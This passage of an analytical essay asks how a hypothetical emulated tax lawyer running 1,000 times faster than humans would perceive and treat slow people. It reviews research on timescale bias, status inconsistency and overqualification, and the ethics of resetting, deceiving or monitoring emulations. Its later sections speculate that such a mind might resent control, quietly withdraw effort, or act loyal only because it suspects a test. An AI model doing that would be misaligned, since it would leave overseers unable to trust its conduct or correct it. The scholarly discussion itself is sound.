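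Attachment can develop without kinship, as between adoptive parents and their children, but it usually needs a lot of contact. If Ilse slowed down to human speed for an hour each day to have lunch with her sister and ran at 1,000 times human speed for the other 23, she would live through about 2.6 years between lunches. She would start with all the affection she had before the scan, but keeping it up would be more like keeping up a friendship with someone overseas than like living with a child.

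Babies also have large eyes, round cheeks and small chins, which many people find hard to resist. Ben has a grown man's face, and his slow thinking doesn't make it more appealing.

Parents can also put up with a toddler's tantrums partly because they see progress from month to month and know the child will outgrow them. Ilse experiences more than 80 years in each outside month, and Ben would still think at human speed after 18 outside years. He could catch up only if somebody scanned him too.

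Social norms may be easier to transfer than any of these. Neighbours criticise neglectful parents, and courts can take their children away. A society could make fast emulations responsible for the people who depend on them, but it would have to enforce the rule faster than human inspectors can work. Ilse would already have the norms she grew up with, although these are mostly about respecting other adults' choices rather than looking after them.

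Ilse would have one advantage over parents, who can't remember being babies. She remembers being a slow adult, including what she wanted and how she disliked being hurried. That memory could help her understand Ben, at least until it faded over centuries of subjective time.

Even if Ilse came to feel like a parent, Ben might not welcome it. Good parents overrule small children all the time because the children can't yet judge what is safe. Someone who felt like a parent to slow adults might try to decide where they travelled and how they spent their money, for their own good. Dearnaley's fear that a very moral upload could become a micromanaging autocrat fits such a person better than a cruel one.

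## How slow people appear to a fast observer

A parent who overrules a child usually still sees that the child wants something, but Ilse might stop seeing that Ben does. To her, each step he walks lasts about nine minutes, and his "good morning" lasts more than ten. If people find it hard to see a mind in anything so slow, her speed could make her treat him worse even if she had no power over him, didn't feel powerful, and noticed nothing unusual about the pace of her thoughts.

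### Four studies of speed and mind

*Mind attribution* is psychologists' term for judging that something has thoughts, intentions and feelings. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) proposed in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* that people attribute the most mind to things that move at about human speed.

In Study 1, 240 people rated how fast various things move and how much each appears to have a mind by marking 115-millimetre lines. The 22 things included rocks, vines, sloths, dogs, hummingbirds and humans, and each person rated 10 or 11 of them. Humans averaged 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 32 and rocks 6. The further something's speed was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in three groups of participants. Rocks and plants could inflate these correlations, because they are slow and few people credit them with minds.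 But the pattern also held among the 17 non-human animals, and brain weight didn't explain it. These animals also differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

Study 2 therefore used unfamiliar things. The researchers showed 63 students nine films of robots, action figures such as a plastic Godzilla, and a rectangle that seemed to follow a circle. Each student saw three films at about human speed, three at 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed, and three at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. The students saw the most consciousness, thought, intention and intelligence in things moving at human speed, and were especially reluctant to see any in the fastest films. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that very fast movement may look automated. If so, Ben might also fail to see a mind in Ilse, whose answers reach him almost instantly.

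In Study 3, forty-nine students watched films of real pedestrians on a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The first pedestrian walked at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres per second, and the middle speed was normal for a city of that size. Students rated how competent, intelligent and smart the person seemed, and how much the person appeared to have a mind. The pedestrian at the middle speed scored highest, even in a comparison of the first films alone.

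In Studies 2 and 3, the slow films also lasted much longer than the fast ones, so viewers might have lost interest. Study 4 removed this problem by keeping the film at 35 seconds. Ninety-four students watched a purple blob ooze down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob's speed never changed, but the people in the background moved at the blob's speed, a third of that speed or 3.3 times that speed. Students saw the most mind in the blob when the people matched its speed. The effect was small and, going by the published statistics, right at the usual threshold for significance.

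This suggests that people judge speed against whoever else is in view. If Ilse watches Ben's office through a camera, everyone she sees is as slow as Ben, so his pace is normal for that office. But if she spends her days with emulations as fast as she is, they may become her standard. No study varied the observer's own speed, so the evidence can't show which standard she would use.

A preliminary test for Study 4 more closely resembles her view of the office. Thirty-two people rated the background pedestrians. They noticed the differences in speed, but they thought the pedestrians looked equally normal and had equally full minds in all three films, even when the whole street moved at a third of its usual pace. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

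### When reading a mind is useful

Morewedge and colleagues explain the bias by saying that mind reading is most useful with creatures that move at about our own speed. If you realise that a dog wants your sandwich, you can protect the sandwich. Working out what a much faster creature wants is less useful, because you can neither catch it nor escape it, and a fixed rule such as "play dead" works better. You don't need to predict a very slow thing either, because you can easily outmanoeuvre it. They add that people may see minds more readily in things that resemble themselves.

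None of the four studies tested whether usefulness caused the bias, but an experiment by Waytz and colleagues provides some support for this idea. People saw more human-like mental states in a robot when they could earn money by predicting what it would do next, according to *Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis (Zhuzha, 2011).

If usefulness is the cause, Ilse will lose interest in Ben's mind only if she can safely ignore what he is about to do. She can out-think him, but if he controls her power supply, she has good reason to work out what he wants, and plenty of time to do it.

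### Dislike of unusual speeds

Intelligence and competence are flattering traits, so the students in Study 3 may have given low ratings because they disliked people who walked oddly, rather than because they saw less mind in them. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) tested this by adding unflattering mental traits. Scheming takes at least as much thought as being helpful, so someone who seems to have more mind should seem more capable of both.

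Fifty-one students watched the earlier pedestrian films in a pilot study, and 96 watched them in the main study. The table gives average ratings from the main study, on a seven-point scale.

| | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight good traits | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Eight bad traits | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |
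| Lonely | 5.31 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| Patient | 5.07 | 4.69 | 3.02 |

Students gave the average walker more good traits and fewer bad ones, which fits a dislike of unusual speeds better than a general failure to see minds in the other walkers. How much they liked each walker accounted for about 22 per cent of the link between unusual speed and good traits, and 63 per cent of the link with bad ones. These figures come from correlations, so students might instead have liked a walker less because they had already judged him irritable.

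A student who rates a slow walker as lonely is imagining that person's feelings, and so assumes the walker has a mind. Hernandez and colleagues studied only human walkers, so their explanation may not cover the robots and animals. But Ben is human, and their results suggest that Ilse is more likely to misjudge him than to forget that he has a mind.

The two explanations also make different predictions over time. Slow people would be unusual to Ilse on her first day at high speed, but after a few subjective years they would be the only kind of human she ever saw. Any dislike of them for being unusual should then fade. But if she ignores slow people because she can outmanoeuvre them, she should keep ignoring them, since doing so would be just as easy as before.

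Zhuzha found no bias among 64 students who watched a lone pedestrian walk at 3.9, 4.7 or 5.7 kilometres an hour. The average ratings of mind were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7. Those speeds are all common, whereas the slow and fast walkers in the original films moved at about 2.4 and 7.3 kilometres an hour on a street with other people. The thesis study was small, but it suggests that ordinary differences in pace don't matter much, and that a walker may have to stand out from a crowd for the bias to appear.

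Zhuzha also secretly timed the students as they walked down a corridor to drop off a questionnaire. Those whose pace matched the pedestrian's attributed no more mind to the pedestrian than the others did. This is mild evidence against the idea that people use their own speed as the standard, though the study didn't test anything close to a 1,000-fold difference in speed.

### The resemblance to power

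An emulation that overlooked what slow people think and feel would look much like the powerful person in approach-inhibition theory, who can safely ignore other people's interests. A colleague might find it hard to tell whether Ilse was ignoring him because she controlled his pay or because he seemed almost motionless to her.

The causes are different, though. A boss can neglect a subordinate who moves at a normal speed, because the boss needs little from them. But slowness would affect how someone looks even to an observer who depended on them completely. The usefulness explanation blurs this distinction somewhat, because it also implies that people attend less to those they can safely ignore.

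An experiment could separate the effects of power and slowness. Researchers could show people a video message from a stranger, at normal speed or slowed down, and tell half of the viewers that the stranger would decide their bonus. If inattention comes from power, those viewers should think harder about the stranger than the other viewers do, at either speed. If slowness itself makes minds harder to perceive, the slowed stranger should seem less thoughtful even to viewers whose bonus is at stake.

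Taking away Ilse's authority over Ben would limit the harm she could do to him, but he would still look just as slow to her. To change that, her supervisors would have to change what she sees. It is uncertain how much harm the impression would do, because the studies of speed measured ratings of strangers after films lasting seconds or minutes, and none tested whether viewers would treat the slow strangers worse.

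### At a thousand to one

Some writers expect very fast minds to see humans as we see plants. The scientist James Lovelock makes the comparison in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* and adds that future electronic beings might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch recommends showing people a film of a nearly motionless crowd and asking them to imagine machines that see humans as "plant-like or rock-like" objects they could take apart for fuel.

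Lovelock was less gloomy about the comparison than Critch. In BBC Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, he pointed out that people like plants and have all kinds of relationships with them. But liking plants doesn't stop people from mowing them. A better objection is that Ilse can ask Ben what he wants and get a reply in English, which she can't do with a plant.

The experiments can't settle the matter, because they stop far short of Ilse's speed ratio. The slowest film in Study 2 ran about 14 times slower than normal, and Ben would appear to her 70 times slower than that. If he walked past a camera, he would cover 1.35 millimetres in each second she experienced, roughly eight times the speed of the tip of a wall clock's minute hand. She might hardly see him move. He would then look more like a photograph than a sloth, and people don't usually conclude from a photograph that its subject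 has no mind.

Slowness can even make people seem to be thinking more about what they do. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments in which 1,610 participants watched footage of a real murder or of violent contact in American football. Slow motion made the acts look more intentional, partly because viewers felt that the person had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, the effect remained even when viewers knew how much time had really passed.

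If Ben knocks a cup of coffee onto a keyboard, the half-second sweep of his elbow lasts more than eight subjective minutes for Ilse. She may find it hard to believe that he couldn't have stopped. She would then be overestimating how much he thought during the sweep, and could blame him for accidents.

Experience may protect against this mistake. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed*, showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English football officials. They judged 54 per cent of the incidents deliberate at quarter speed and 56 per cent in real time, a difference that was not significant. However, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who saw slow-motion clips tended to choose harsher penalties.

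### Ways to remove the contrast

Ilse could communicate with Ben in writing instead of watching him live. A finished message looks the same whether its author took a minute or a month. Writing would hide his slow movements, but she would still have to wait for his answers, and people judge others by how long they take to respond. The Conversation's *Awkward pauses in online calls make us see people differently* reports that a 1.2-second transmission delay made the other speaker seem less attentive, friendly and self-disciplined, even though the equipment caused it. *Slow Lies* reports that people who answer slowly also seem less sincere.

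In ordinary conversation, the gap between speakers is about a fifth of a second, according to *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. Ilse would experience even that as more than three minutes. But whether a delay seems rude depends on what people expect. People don't usually think a friend is inattentive because a letter took two days to arrive, and if Ilse treats Ben as someone she exchanges letters with, his delays should bother her less.

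Recordings would also let her see his face. If Ben films a five-minute message, she waits nearly three and a half subjective days for him to finish, then watches it in five subjective minutes at a speed that looks natural to her. Study 2 supports this remedy, because viewers saw more mind in the same robots and toys when the films ran at about human speed. Recordings might work best if she didn't also watch him live. The psychologist Eugene Caruso and his colleagues found that showing people both speeds reduced the slow-motion bias but didn't eliminate it (WTTW, *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*).

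The most complete remedy is for Ilse to slow down to human speed, so that Ben looks and sounds as he would have before her scan. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that this would save computing power, though not memory. The main drawback is that during a one-hour meeting at Ben's speed, Ilse could have done 1,000 subjective hours of work, or 25 40-hour weeks. The company might reasonably refuse to give up that much work every day, but it could insist that she slow down before making any serious decision about him.

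Coming back from such a meeting might feel strange for a while. *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions* (Mather, Sharman and Parsons, 2017) found that after 30 seconds of slow-motion video, people thought normal walking looked too fast. After 30 seconds of fast-forward, they needed the film sped up before it looked natural. The visual system evidently adjusts quickly to modest changes in speed, but the study doesn't show that it could adjust to a man who barely moves.

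Ilse also knows why Ben looks slow, because she used to live at his speed. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people who know their own pace is abnormal, such as those with a serious injury, may rely on it less when they judge others. Ilse's knowledge should stop her from sincerely believing that Ben has no mind, but it may not correct every passing impression. People who knew the true length of the slow-motion footage still saw too much intent in it.

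A fast observer may also expect to be slow again one day. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that emulations would have useful careers of perhaps a subjective century before having to retire to a slower speed. This gives fast emulations a selfish reason to want slow minds treated well, but the low status of slow emulations might outweigh that reason. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts because they would be less aware of events than working emulations and slower to respond, even though everyone would know that they had once been fast.

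## Capable minds under other people's control

A company that can make Ilse slow down for a meeting can also pause her, copy her, move her to other work or restart her from an earlier copy. She may understand tax better than anyone at the company, including the people who decide whether she runs tomorrow. Pausing her is painless, because she experiences nothing until she resumes. A reset is much worse for her, because at 1,000 times human speed, going back to last week's copy erases 19 subjective years of memories.

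Most research on power is about people who control others, so little of it applies to someone in her position. Sociologists have studied people who rank high in some ways and low in others, and psychologists have studied people whose jobs are beneath their abilities. She has more in common with these people than with a chief executive.

### High on one ladder, low on another

In *Status Crystallization* (1954), the American sociologist Gerhard Lenski objected to ranking everyone on a single social scale. He ranked Detroit residents separately by income, occupation, education and ethnicity, and called a person's status highly "crystallized" if all four ranks were similar. A taxi driver with a doctorate would not have a highly crystallized status, and later sociologists called such a mismatch *status inconsistency*.

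Lenski found that people with mismatched ranks were more likely to be politically liberal. This held whichever ranks were high, although some mismatches were more closely linked to liberalism than others. According to the encyclopedia entry *status crystallization*, the idea is that mismatched ranks make a person's standing ambiguous, which creates social tension. For example, a client who consults Ilse might not know whether to treat her as an eminent lawyer or as office equipment.

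Other researchers extended the theory to stress and illness, with mixed results. Smith (1996), in *The Career of Status Crystallization*, a history of the idea, reports that Hornung found more psychological stress among people with more inconsistent ranks. Harmon and Gray linked inconsistency to coronary heart disease in 1974, but withdrew the result two years later after discovering flaws in their sample. Zurcher and Wilson predicted that highly educated people with low incomes, such as unemployed sociologists with doctorates, would oppose the government more strongly.

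Lenski's four status hierarchies did not include ability or authority, so applying his theory to Ilse stretches it. But it would predict that she becomes tense or rebellious because her ranks in ability and authority don't match, not simply because one of them is low.

### Separating the gap from the ranks

That prediction is very hard to test. Suppose researchers score many emulations on ability (*A*), authority (*P*) and resentment (*R*), and want to know whether the gap between ability and authority has an effect of its own. They might fit this equation:

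*R* = *aA* + *bP* + *c*(*A* − *P*)

Rearranging it gives

*R* = (*a* + *c*)*A* + (*b* − *c*)*P*

The data can reveal *a* + *c* and *b* − *c*, but not the three separate numbers. Say that resentment rises by 2 points for each step up in ability and falls by 1 point for each step up in authority. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Effect of ability itself (*a*) | Effect of authority itself (*b*) | Effect of the gap (*c*) |
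|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the top row, inconsistency has no effect. In the bottom row, ability has no effect by itself, and authority makes people more resentful, but the gap outweighs authority's effect. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help to choose between the two rows.

The sociologist Hubert Blalock raised this objection in the 1960s and proposed multiplying the ranks together to test whether a combination of ranks had an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. Smith reports that Jackson and Curtis tried this in 1972, running 2,064 tests on 43 outcomes, and found "little or no evidence for mobility or inconsistency effects". With that many tests, about 100 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance alone.

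Defenders of the theory replied that Lenski had never meant multiplication. Hope suggested describing people by the sum of their ranks and the difference between them. This is a reasonable way to think about status, but it fits the data exactly as well as the two original ranks, so there is no empirical reason to prefer it. Researchers could also measure the size of the gap and ignore its direction. They could then estimate the gap's effect if the effects of the ranks themselves are linear. But this measure would put Ilse in the same category as an incompetent boss.

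Research on social mobility has the same problem, because the distance somebody has moved is the difference between their present class and their original one. *Beyond the Diagonal Reference Model* (Fosse and Pfeffer, 2025) shows that the method used in almost all recent studies of mobility in many cases pushes the estimated effect of moving towards zero. A study that used this method and found no effect is therefore weak evidence that moving up or down doesn't matter.

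Status inconsistency has been neither proven nor refuted, but the company may not need to settle the question. If it wants to know how Ilse would react to more authority, with her ability unchanged, the answer is *b* − *c*, which it can estimate from the data. In the example, each step up in authority lowers resentment by 1 point in every row of the table.

### Power without respect

Experiments have given clearer results for one mismatch, having power without status. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) randomly assigned 213 students to roles in a fictional consulting firm. Idea Producers read that other students admired their role, while Workers, who did menial jobs such as checking for typos, read that other students looked down on them.

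Every participant then chose the tasks a partner would have to do to enter a draw for $50. In the high-power condition, the partner had no such control over the participant. In the low-power condition, a partner who disliked the chosen tasks could remove the participant from the draw. The two-by-two design combined high or low status with high or low power.

The list had ten tasks. Five were mild, such as telling a funny joke or doing five push-ups. A separate group of 58 students had found the other five more demeaning. These included barking like a dog three times and saying "I am filthy" five times. Participants could choose as many tasks as they liked.

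People with power and low status chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for people with power and high status, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Among people with little power, status made no significant difference. The combination of power and low status had no special effect on the number of mild tasks people chose.

Fast and colleagues suggest that a lack of respect gives people a motive to put others down, and that power frees them to act on it. This is plausible, but the experiment gives only modest support for the combined effect (*p* = 0.03). It also doesn't show what the people with neither power nor status felt. They had good reason to be polite to a partner who could take away their chance of $50, so they may have been just as resentful but hidden it.

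In *When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide* (2016), Eric Anicich and colleagues, including all three original researchers, extended the work. Their five studies linked power without status to conflict and demeaning treatment, both between individual co-workers and across organisations.

These results shouldn't be read as a warning about Ilse, because she has ability without power, whereas a clerk who can reject an expenses claim but whom nobody respects has power without status. Ilse can't make anyone do a demeaning task such as barking like a dog. Fast and colleagues point out that someone in a low-status role may be highly competent, so ability is a third dimension, which their experiment did not vary. Fast and Chen's studies did consider competence, but the aggressive people in them had power and felt incompetent, the reverse of Ilse's position.

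The results would be relevant if the company put Ilse in charge of people who regarded her as equipment. However able she was, she would then have power without respect, as the clerk does. Fast and colleagues speculate that respect or a chance of promotion might prevent the bad behaviour, and the company could easily try either.

### Workers who feel overqualified

Employees who believe they are more qualified than their job requires are a better comparison. Psychologists call this belief *perceived overqualification*. A historian who answers phones in a call centre has abilities her job doesn't use, and her employer decides what she does all day.

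Ge and Sekiguchi combined 233 studies with a total of 89,617 people and found that feeling overqualified has two opposing effects. It gives people a sense that they have plenty of personal resources, such as skills, which makes them more likely to take initiative and help others, and less likely to harm their employer. But it also goes with a feeling that the workplace gives them too little, which has the opposite effects on their behaviour. The two effects could average close to zero even if both were strong.

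Another meta-analysis, *Capable fish or deficient ponds* (2024), describes similarly mixed effects of feeling overqualified. People who feel overqualified are less motivated, which harms their performance and well-being, but they can also feel more confident and more in control of their work, which improves both.

Confidence and control over one's own work resemble a sense of power only slightly. Such control is closer to independence than to influence over other people, and the evidence on confidence is inconsistent. In pooled results from 321 articles, feeling overqualified was not significantly correlated with self-esteem or belief in one's own abilities. It was associated with more anger, boredom and behaviour that harms the employer, and with more people leaving.

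People who feel overqualified are more often angry and bored, whereas approach-inhibition theory associates power with good moods and attention to rewards. This counts against the view that superiority feels like power. The comparison is imperfect because people can feel overqualified when they aren't, and some of those surveyed may have been vain or unhappy at work for other reasons. But vain people would probably have high self-esteem, which makes the lack of a link between feeling overqualified and self-esteem more striking.

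The usual explanation for the anger is *relative deprivation*, the feeling of having less than one deserves compared with some standard. *Job attributes affect the relationship between perceived overqualification and retention* explains that overqualified workers compare themselves with their peers, expect similar status, pay and relationships, and become angry and resentful when the job falls short. It cites a study by Erdogan and colleagues in which relative deprivation helped explain the link between overqualification and well-being.

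A rival explanation is that the job is a bad fit for Ilse. If easy work bores her, the company can give her harder tax problems. But if she thinks she deserves more say, harder problems may make things worse, because she will see each one she solves as another reason to be in charge.

Her resentment would also depend on what she compares her situation with. If she compares herself with other emulations working on the same terms, she may not feel worse off. But she remembers being a lawyer who could resign, go home and vote, and by that standard she has lost a great deal. Her speed could make the contrast more noticeable, because she would experience long waits for permission from a manager with half her knowledge.

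Unlike most employees, Ilse can't leave a job she resents. *Perceived overqualification, counterproductive work behaviors and withdrawal* treats anger as the cause of two possible reactions, harming the employer in retaliation or withdrawing from the work. Ilse can't look for another job, so she could withdraw only by putting in less effort. Resignation rates among overqualified people therefore can't show how such people behave when they are unable to resign.

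### Slaves with rare skills

Some skilled people in history were not free to leave. Frederick Douglass learned to read as an enslaved boy in Baltimore, after his master had warned that reading would make him discontented and of no value as a slave. In his *Narrative* (1845), he wrote that the discontent came as predicted. He sometimes felt that learning to read had been "a curse rather than a blessing", because it showed him his condition without offering a remedy.

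Relative deprivation theory would predict this, because Douglass's new ability raised his idea of what he could have while his position stayed the same. But he was writing to persuade readers that slavery was intolerable, and people hated being enslaved whether or not they were educated. His account shows that ability can add to resentment, but not that it is the main cause.

Tiro, the secretary of the Roman statesman Cicero, seems to have responded very differently. He was a highly educated slave whom Cicero relied on and freed in 53 BC. Tiro kept working for Cicero and helped preserve his writings after his death, which looks like real attachment to the man and the work. However, much of what we know about their relationship comes from Cicero's letters, and a slave had good reason to seem content.

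Slave soldiers are a more misleading comparison. Rulers in medieval Egypt bought boys, many of them Turkic, and trained them as elite cavalry known as Mamluks. The Mamluks were usually freed when their training ended, and often stayed loyal to their former master and to the men they had trained with. In 1250, Mamluk officers took over the government of Egypt. Their rulers had depended on them for defence, so they already had structural power, as an army usually does. The takeover is therefore evidence about what people do with power, but it doesn't prove that very capable servants become ambitious or show how ability feels to people without power.

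None of these people is much like Ilse. Slave owners controlled people through violence and the threat of selling them away from their families, which gave slaves reasons for hatred that she may not share. She might also have agreed to the scan. But her position is weaker than Tiro's in one way, because Cicero could not have replaced him overnight with an identical secretary. The skilled slaves whose thoughts we know about were also exceptional, since most left no record of how they felt.

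### How Ilse might respond

Resentment is the best-supported reaction, though most of the evidence comes from surveys of people in far milder circumstances. It should be strongest if Ilse believes her ability entitles her to a say, remembers having had one, and sees less able people making decisions about her. It could also develop quickly as the company measures time.

She might instead withdraw, doing exactly what the company asks and no more. Emerson observed that weaker parties often learn to care less about what they can't have, which suggests how this could happen. A manager could easily mistake her withdrawal for contentment. The signs would be things she stops doing, such as pointing out errors in work nobody asked her to check.

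Ilse may also be attached to her role. She ranks high only in expertise, so she may take great pride in it and dislike sharing her work with another tax lawyer, or even a second copy of herself. The evidence for this is weaker. Smith describes a related hypothesis by Zimmerman, that people who rank high in some ways and low in others act according to their highest rank, and reports that Zimmerman's own findings did not support it.

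The gap may have no effect if she accepts it as legitimate. A civil servant often knows much more about taxation than the finance minister, but takes orders without feeling humiliated because the minister answers to voters. Zurcher and Wilson argued that upbringing and social norms can make some kinds of inconsistency tolerable. People may also not notice the gap. Smith cites a 1978 critique in which two sociologists found little or no correlation between the inconsistency researchers measured and the inconsistency people felt.

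Legitimacy in this sense means only that people accept an arrangement, which may still be unfair. The systematic underemployment of minorities was one example of a tolerable inconsistency. If Ilse never complains, the company may have treated her justly, or she may have learned to expect nothing better.

Mistaking resentment for corruption could do harm. Suppose Ilse becomes curt and dismissive. Her manager might conclude that Ilse's superiority has made her arrogant, and take away the little discretion she has. If she is resentful because she has so little say, this will make her more resentful.

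The company could test which explanation is right more cleanly than any psychologist has been able to with human employees. It could start twenty copies from the same saved state, give ten of them some real say over their work, and compare how all twenty treat people. The ten with more say should behave worse if power makes her dismissive, and better if she resents having too little of it. But the experiment would use twenty people as research subjects, and unless the company keeps running them afterwards, it would have to decide what happens to at least nineteen of them.

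### Safety and fair treatment

That decision is hard because emulations, unlike ordinary software, may have interests that matter morally. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if an AI system has such interests, the usual ways of making it safe could easily wrong it. They focus on *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals fit human values.

Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever Emma makes an undesirable choice in a test, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It deceives her about whether she is in the real world, monitors her thoughts, deletes many copies of her and finally sells her labour. They identify ten wrongs in this process: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing,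 surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

Ilse avoids some of them. She begins as a copy of one adult with settled values, so the company doesn't have to spend millions of subjective years assembling a coherent mind. But it may still confine her, inspect her brain, keep the fees for her work and deny her a vote. A reset is harder to classify. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive having her memory erased, but they count deleting a whole copy as destroying a person. When the company restores last week's Ilse, it either erases her memory of the 19 subjective years she has lived since or kills her, and philosophers disagree about which.

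A company might say that it can make up for the harm by giving her plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that doing someone a favour doesn't cancel a wrong, and that benefits to one copy can't compensate another. A company might also say that a less scrupulous competitor will get there first. They answer that if every company reasons this way, the companies will together create the race each fears.

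A more interesting defence is that the company could make her want to serve. Philosophers have imagined artificial people who are created to love their work, and some argue that this would be permissible. Bradley and Saad object that Emma could not start out with such values, so the company would have to instil them through treatment that itself requires her consent. The same problem would arise if the company restarted Ilse every time she complained until one version of her agreed to everything, because her agreement would mainly reflect the number of attempts.

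Their argument doesn't depend on certainty that emulations are conscious. Because so many copies live through so many lifetimes, they think a justification would be needed even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's. They conclude that there should be a strong presumption against creating such systems until people have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

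Their argument is strongest against the harshest methods. Many ordinary controls are less extreme than Emma's treatment. Ilse loses no memories when the company pauses her for an hour, and a rule that two humans must approve her decisions limits her no more than similar rules limit a bank manager. Deceiving her, rewriting her values and erasing decades of her life are much harder to defend. The conflict between safety and fair treatment is as severe as Emma's story suggests only if milder controls aren't enough to keep other people safe.

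### The 2026 dispute over model welfare

AI companies have begun to argue about a similar question for their existing models, which are not emulations of anyone. In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company wrote that it was unsure whether Claude was a *moral patient*, something whose interests matter morally, but that the question was "live enough to warrant caution". In February, it interviewed Claude Opus 3, a model it was retiring, about the model's preferences, and then set up a blog for the model.

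Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious, that consciousness very likely requires biology, and that a system trained to believe it may have rights could be impossible to control. In December, EconoTimes reported that he would oppose comparable measures at Microsoft as long as he held his post (*Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, 2026).

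Suleyman also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so it is unsurprising that Claude expresses the same uncertainty. This is a good reason not to treat such statements as evidence of an inner life. But a company that trained a model to deny having feelings could learn just as little from the denials, so the argument doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong to be unsure.

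If only living things can be conscious, a computer model of Ilse's brain would feel nothing, however well it imitated her, and nobody could wrong her by switching it off. It would also not count as an emulation in the sense used here.

Suleyman's concern about control resembles the theory of relative deprivation, since both imply that a mind will be harder to manage if it expects more than it gets. He would avoid this by never teaching AI systems to expect anything. This wouldn't work for Ilse unless someone altered her memories, because she would wake up after the scan already believing she had rights. To honestly narrow the gap between what she expects and what she gets, the company would have to treat her better or give her good reasons to accept its control.

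## Four situations a fast emulation could be in

Suppose the company starts four copies of Ilse from the same saved state and runs each at 1,000 times human speed. The copies begin with the same character, so if they treat people differently a subjective year later, speed alone can't be the reason.

One copy works alone on a sealed server, writing a treatise on tax law that nobody outside can read. She has no structural power and knows it, so she would score near the bottom of the Sense of Power scale. She never sees anyone, including slow people. She also has no status, apart from her memories of being respected.

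Another copy advises a government ministry. Officials nearly always follow her advice, but she owns nothing and can't give orders. Her structural power depends on whether the ministry could get the same advice elsewhere, so it may be great or negligible. Officials think highly of her, and she probably feels powerful when she hears that they have acted on one of her memos. She also has constant reminders of how slow they are.

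The company promotes a third copy to run a department. She sets Ben's pay and owns shares. She has high status and much structural power, and she probably feels powerful unless Ben keeps ignoring her. Human staff look slow to her when she deals with them, though that might not be often. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because a leader could run fast and fill sensitive posts with "spurs", short-lived copies of an emulation made for one task. A manager whose deputies were all copies of herself would hear few requests from anyone unlike her.

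The last copy prepares clients' tax returns. The company keeps the fees and restores her saved state every night. She has no structural power and little reason to feel powerful. Her clients think more slowly than she does, and they may admire her expertise while treating her as equipment. Hanson considers slavery among emulations possible, but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. That might make owners rarer, but it wouldn't help an emulation who is already owned.

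### What each view predicts

In the table, "change" means the boldness and inattention to others that researchers attribute to power.

| | Control over others is necessary | Feeling powerful is enough | Fast thinking feels powerful | Speed turns into control | Do the views disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated thinker | No change | Change only if knowing that she outclasses everyone makes her feel powerful | No change | No change, as she can't gain control of anything | Yes, on whether superiority is enough |
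| Adviser | Change if the ministry really depends on her and she knows it | Change if she believes that it does, even wrongly | No change | No change until her advice wins her control | Yes, on the cause and the timing |
| Manager | Change | Change if she feels powerful | No change | Change, starting when she gains control | Only the fast-thinking view clearly differs |
| Reset worker | No change | Change only if superiority makes her feel powerful | No change | No change while the company keeps what she earns | Yes, on whether superiority is enough |

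In the fast-thinking column, her whole brain is assumed to speed up evenly, so her thoughts feel normal. If only speed measured by the clock mattered, all four copies would change equally.

The manager is a poor test because she has control, status and a sense of power all at once. If she becomes domineering, her behavior would fit three of the views. The worker is little better as a test because she lives under threat, so any curtness with clients could come from resentment rather than a sense of superiority.

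The isolated thinker has no such complications, because her speed can affect her only through her beliefs about it. The company could therefore isolate two copies, tell one that she runs 1,000 times faster than people outside, and tell the other that she runs at human speed. Afterwards, each could divide some money between herself and a stranger. Years of isolation should change both copies in similar ways. If the copy who knew her speed was bolder or more selfish than the other, superiority without control would be enough to change a person, and the strict view would be wrong.

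That test requires lying to one of the copies. Avoiding the lie would mean actually running her at human speed, but she would need 2.7 outside years to experience as much as the other copy does in a day.

The adviser's situation can separate the effects of having control from the effects of believing one has it. The company could convince an adviser whom the ministry ignores that the ministry obeys her, and convince an adviser whom the ministry relies on that it ignores her. If only belief matters, the first adviser should change and the second should not. The strict view predicts no change in the first.

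Hanson points out a difficulty for tests like these. He expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and be especially loyal. An adviser who suddenly learned that a ministry obeyed her might behave well because she suspected a test.

Other people's slowness is another possible cause, which none of the four views covers. If the adviser, the manager and the worker all became dismissive but the isolated thinker did not, that slowness would be one of the most likely causes.

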